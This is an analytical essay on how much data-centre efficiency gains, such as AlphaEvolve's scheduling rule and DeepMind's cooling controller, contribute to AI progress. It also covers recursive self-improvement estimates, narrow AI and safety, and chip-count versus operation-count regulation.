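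Money has become tighter, but it does not yet seem to be the main limit. Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026, its first negative cash flow in 22 years as a public company. The shortfall grew to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. But Cai and Sriram report that Alphabet kept its plan to invest $195–205 billion in 2026 and expects to invest significantly more in 2027. A company that had run out of money for computing would cut its plans. Investors could still force a change. Alphabet's shares fell 10% after the results, and one investor said that a $300 billion budget for 2027 might scare the market.

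### Savings in money

An efficiency gain that doesn't directly add computing capacity may still save money that a company can spend on training. Ashkenazi said in February that freeing up capital helps Alphabet invest more, but in March she said that some of the savings might be reinvested in the highest-priority areas and some might become profit. Neither Alphabet transcript links a particular saving to a training run.

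Cutting overhead by 15% across Google's whole fleet would save around $17–27 million a year on electricity, or only about 0.01% of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026. This estimate assumes the same starting PUE and electricity prices as the earlier 100 MW example.

Buying fewer servers could save more. Alphabet expects to spend around 60% of its 2026 infrastructure investment on servers, or about $120 billion if infrastructure takes nearly all of its planned investment. Suppose a quarter of that, $30 billion, pays for ordinary servers, and AlphaEvolve's rule lets Google buy 0.7% fewer of them. The company would save $210 million a year. Spending all of the savings on accelerators would increase the accelerator budget, $90 billion in this example, by about 0.2%.

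Alphabet might spend the $210 million on something other than accelerators. Spread over four quarters, it is about $50 million a quarter, less than 1% of the $9.1 billion cash shortfall in the third quarter of 2026. If Alphabet did try to buy more accelerators, it would gain computing capacity only if suppliers could deliver the chips and a data center had the power to run them.

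## How much these gains add to AI progress

A better scheduler or cooling controller raises a fleet's output once, and the gain then stays roughly the same size. The compute used to train frontier models, by contrast, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A one-time gain therefore lets developers reach a given amount of training compute sooner, and the growth rate makes it easy to calculate how many days sooner.

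### Converting a gain into days

If training compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, it grows by G^(d/365) in *d* days. A one-time gain of *g* multiplies compute by 1 + *g*. Setting the two equal gives:

**Days gained = 365 × ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(G)**

If *G* is 5, AlphaEvolve's 0.7% gain is worth 1.6 days of AI progress. The 1.6% gain in IT power from Google's 2016 cooling result is worth 3.6 days. Closing every gap at the illustrative 63 MW site would raise its useful power by about 60%, which is worth 106 days.

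The lead stays the same over time. A developer who would have reached some amount of compute on March 10 reaches it on March 8 instead, and a year later is still less than two days ahead. Uncertainty about the growth rate hardly matters for small gains. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, so a 0.7% gain gives a lead of 1.4 to 1.8 days.

These figures are high estimates of how much better operations contribute. They include training's usual share of the gain, although AlphaEvolve's rule packs only CPU and memory. They also add the gain to the trend, but the fivefold growth probably already includes some past improvements in operations, because a run that wastes less time performs more arithmetic.

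The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Value of 0.7% | Value of 1.6% | Value of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for training | 15× | 0.9 days | 2.1 days | 63 days |
| Training compute | 5× | 1.6 days | 3.6 days | 106 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 2.8 days | 6.3 days | 187 days |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 6.4 days | 14.5 days | 429 days |

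The top row combines fivefold growth in computation with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. The bottom row approximates a case where companies stop increasing their spending on chips and gain only from better chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of algorithmic progress from other researchers, including the threefold figure. That figure covers pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Another estimate for pretraining is 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. For the whole training process, the estimates are 3.5 and 10 times a year. Even at 2.5 times, a year of algorithmic progress equals 131 separate gains of 0.7%. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication code cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is worth 2.3 days of growth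 in training compute. This is a larger gain than the scheduling rule's, and it certainly went to training.

### The feedback loop

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 announcement of *AlphaEvolve* that the system had made AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve uses. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Two members of Cunningham's team list several definitions in a July note published by METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities. Some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Others require that this feedback be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or that the process run without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the last of these, AI systems that can fully build their own successors.

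The faster Gemini code meets the broadest definition, because Gemini models wrote code that sped up Gemini's training. The scheduling rule meets it only if the capacity it recovered helped to train a model, and no public evidence shows that it did. Neither comes close to meeting the strictest definition, because Google's engineers chose the problems, supplied the tests and decided what to deploy.

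In the operational loop, a better model finds better ways to run data centers, which then provide more useful compute for training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so a weak link weakens the whole loop.

The effect of compute on model quality is the easier link to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In their calibration, a 1% increase in training compute adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5. An extra 0.7% would therefore add less than 0.05 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and the best score among all models rises by about 14 points a year.

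No comparable estimate exists for how much operations improve as models get better. Since 15% more compute adds about one point, the operational loop could sustain itself only if each extra point let AI recover another 15% of useful compute. Even then, the illustrative site would run out of waste to recover after about three points, which is less than three months of progress at the present rate.

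### The ceiling on operational gains

The loop has to stop there because none of the site's shares can exceed 100% and its PUE can't fall below 1. The gains also shrink as a site approaches these limits. Suppose 90% of accelerator time produces progress that is kept, and each new AI model halves the remaining waste. The first model raises the share to 95%, a gain of 5.6%. The second raises it to 97.5%, a gain of 2.6%, and the third adds another 1.3%. The total gain can't exceed 11%, or 24 days of growth in training compute, however many models follow.

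Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in code. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations is 50% efficient, it can at most double in speed. They expect AI to cause temporary "growth spurts" in areas like this, because AI may be especially good at problems with easy, reliable tests but soon run out of improvements to make. A spurt can also end sooner if progress comes to depend on something AI hasn't improved.

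Training methods have had much more room for improvement than data-center operations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The illustrative site could improve its operations by a factor of 1.6.

The loop is also slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a process in which part of each potential gain is lost, further improvements become harder to find, and gains take time to raise research productivity. All three apply to data centers. A new scheduling rule has to pass simulation and then a rollout, and the capacity it recovers has to reach a training run that may last months. By the time the resulting model can look for another rule, ordinary growth has added far more compute than the first rule did.

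Better models already lead to more compute in another way, because companies use them to earn or raise money and then buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this effect "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of individual companies. Growth from buying chips also has limits, but they are much further away than the limit of 100% utilization.

### Whether the wider loop sustains itself

Operations are a small part of the larger loop in which AI speeds up all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether that loop could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or chips. Their condition is:

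**Return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1**

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at 6.5, assuming that a better algorithm helps as much as an equal increase in compute. The remaining term would then have to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

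Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity rises about 9% for each point that model scores increase. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but appears to be getting stronger.

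The true figure for that period may be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Making engineers more productive also raises total research effort by less, because research needs compute too. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2–4% per point.

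But an average over 16 points could hide a sharp rise near the end. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says the authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the estimate is reasonable evidence about the recent past but much weaker for the next few years.

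Better operations could contribute to this larger loop by easing a shortage of compute, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the best arguments against acceleration. AI researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas, so a laboratory with many of them could still be short of chips for experiments. Removing all the waste at a site like the illustrative one would help only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute for experiments triples each year, and at that rate a 60% gain equals about five months of growth.

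### Why small gains could still matter

Much of AI progress consists of small improvements, though any one of them looks trivial compared with yearly growth. The Decoder describes METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of only 4.4% per step.

Operational gains multiply in the same way. An operator who gained 0.7% from scheduling, 1.6% from cooling and 5.6% from fewer interruptions would have 8% more useful compute, equal to about 17 days of growth in training compute if the scheduling gain counts in full. The NanoGPT contestants could also keep making gains for longer, because training methods are not close to a limit. Doubling a site's output takes about 100 gains of 0.7%, and the illustrative site could make only 67 before reaching its limit.

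AI may also find later gains harder to achieve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes code to a robot that helps people pick apples, and addresses the common criticism that agents only take low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models an already well-optimized version of the NanoGPT program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a partial counterexample, because Google's engineers had missed it despite years of improving Borg.

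Efficiency is worth more when companies can't buy more chips or power. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total AI compute has grown, partly because others still own much of that total. If the leading laboratories come to use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast factories produce chips. At the current growth in chip sales, a 0.7% gain in compute would be worth 2.8 days of growth instead of 1.6.

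Training runs may also stop getting longer, which would slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers added chips faster to compensate, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and a 0.7% gain in compute would equal 2 days of growth.

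The difference is greatest for a company that can't expand. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a company with no new site on the way might have to rely on the chips it has. If its compute would otherwise stay the same for a year, an 8% gain from better operations would be its only growth. The formula is undefined in that case, because ln(*G*) is zero.

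Each new generation of hardware also brings new opportunities for improvement. New chips fail in unfamiliar ways and need new code, so a fleet that had reached 95% productive time may drop back to 85%. Recovering those 10 points only returns the fleet to its previous level, but recovering them sooner is valuable. Suppose a new chip delivers 80% of its eventual output for the year it takes engineers to learn to run it well. If AI shortens this to three months, the fleet does 25% more work for the remaining nine months. That is a lead of about 50 days in training compute, although it disappears once the engineers would have caught up on their own.

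AI can also improve the hardware. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google included the change in the design of a later TPU. By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. Google doesn't say how much faster or more efficient the chips became, but the ceiling on gains from operations doesn't apply to hardware improvements.

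Finally, automation frees engineers for other work. Google says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize low-level code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Suppose a laboratory moves enough engineers into research to increase its research staff by 3%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, 3% more researchers would raise total research effort by about 1%. With a return to research of 1, that would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. Saving engineers' time could add more to AI progress than the 0.7% gain in capacity did, if the laboratory uses that time for research.

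### Narrow systems and safety

AlphaEvolve's four-term formula has no model of people or of machine learning, and it can't make plans. At worst, it could waste capacity. People who call narrow AI systems safe usually have this kind of limit in mind, and they are right about the formula's own behavior.

The formula can still give more computing power to people who build much more capable systems. Its effect on AI risk depends on what they do with that power, which nobody can learn by inspecting the formula. The same is true of a better electrical transformer or a cheaper cooling pump. Narrow systems are safe in the sense that they won't pursue harmful goals of their own, but they may still affect how soon someone builds a dangerous system.

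Drexler (2019) makes a broader argument of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that very rapid AI progress is more likely to come from automating the separate tasks of AI research, such as designing chips, developing training algorithms and searching for better model designs, than from a single AI agent that rewrites itself, as many writers had imagined. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. The development process as a whole would improve itself, without any individual system needing to change itself. In his account, this process could produce powerful and potentially dangerous general agents, but it doesn't need them to run.

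Drexler thinks this is good for safety in many respects, since people can give each system a limited task and check its work. He also argues that basic AI research could be fast and largely automated without being dangerous, as long as people manage the applications carefully. But he warns that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents or give more power to people with bad intentions. His argument for using narrow systems is therefore not a reason to ignore what they make possible together.

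AlphaEvolve is an imperfect example of Drexler's point because general-purpose language models wrote its narrow scheduling rule. DeepMind's cooling controller is a better example, because its neural networks learned from data-center records and did nothing else. Both show that a system can increase a fleet's useful compute without general abilities, but they don't show that narrow systems alone could drive rapid AI progress, because people still chose the tasks and built the models that benefited.

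Some of these tools, such as a rule that moves training forward by a day or two at most, don't need the safeguards of a frontier model. Systems that are very good at AI research and little else warrant more concern. Cunningham and colleagues show that improvements in AI research ability alone could accelerate algorithmic progress, even if AI remained much less useful in the rest of the economy. They add that such a system might discover a method that makes later models more broadly capable, for example by letting them learn from far less data.

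### Counting chips and counting operations

A regulator who counted a company's chips to judge how much AI development it can do would miss any gains from using those chips more productively. If two companies each had 100,000 identical chips, and one kept 95% of its chip time productive while the other kept only 80%, the first would get 19% more training done. Outside estimates of computing capacity, such as those for five leading developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), have the same limitation.

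Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, instead use the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, which does reflect higher utilization. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. If interruptions and other inefficiencies hold the run to 35% of peak speed, it performs about 9 × 10^25 operations. At 40%, it performs just over 10^26. A rule that applied above 10^26 operations would cover only the second run, though both use the same number of chips.

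Given the gains that operators have reported, counting chips misjudges usable compute only slightly. A regulator who overlooked AlphaEvolve's rule would underestimate Google's usable capacity by at most 0.7%. The error could grow under a strict limit on the number of chips, which would give companies a strong reason to get more out of each chip. A company whose sites resembled the illustrative one could increase its useful compute by up to 60% without buying a chip, if it also had spare power or could free some.

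Operation counts also have gaps. If a crash forces a job to repeat work, a simple count may include that work twice. In that case, better recovery would let the company train a better model with the same official total. Algorithmic progress is a much larger gap. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a run just below a fixed threshold can produce a model that would have needed almost three times the threshold a year earlier.

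A threshold for individual runs also does not count capacity used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A laboratory that used recovered capacity to run more experiments could find better training methods without increasing the number of operations in its next large run.
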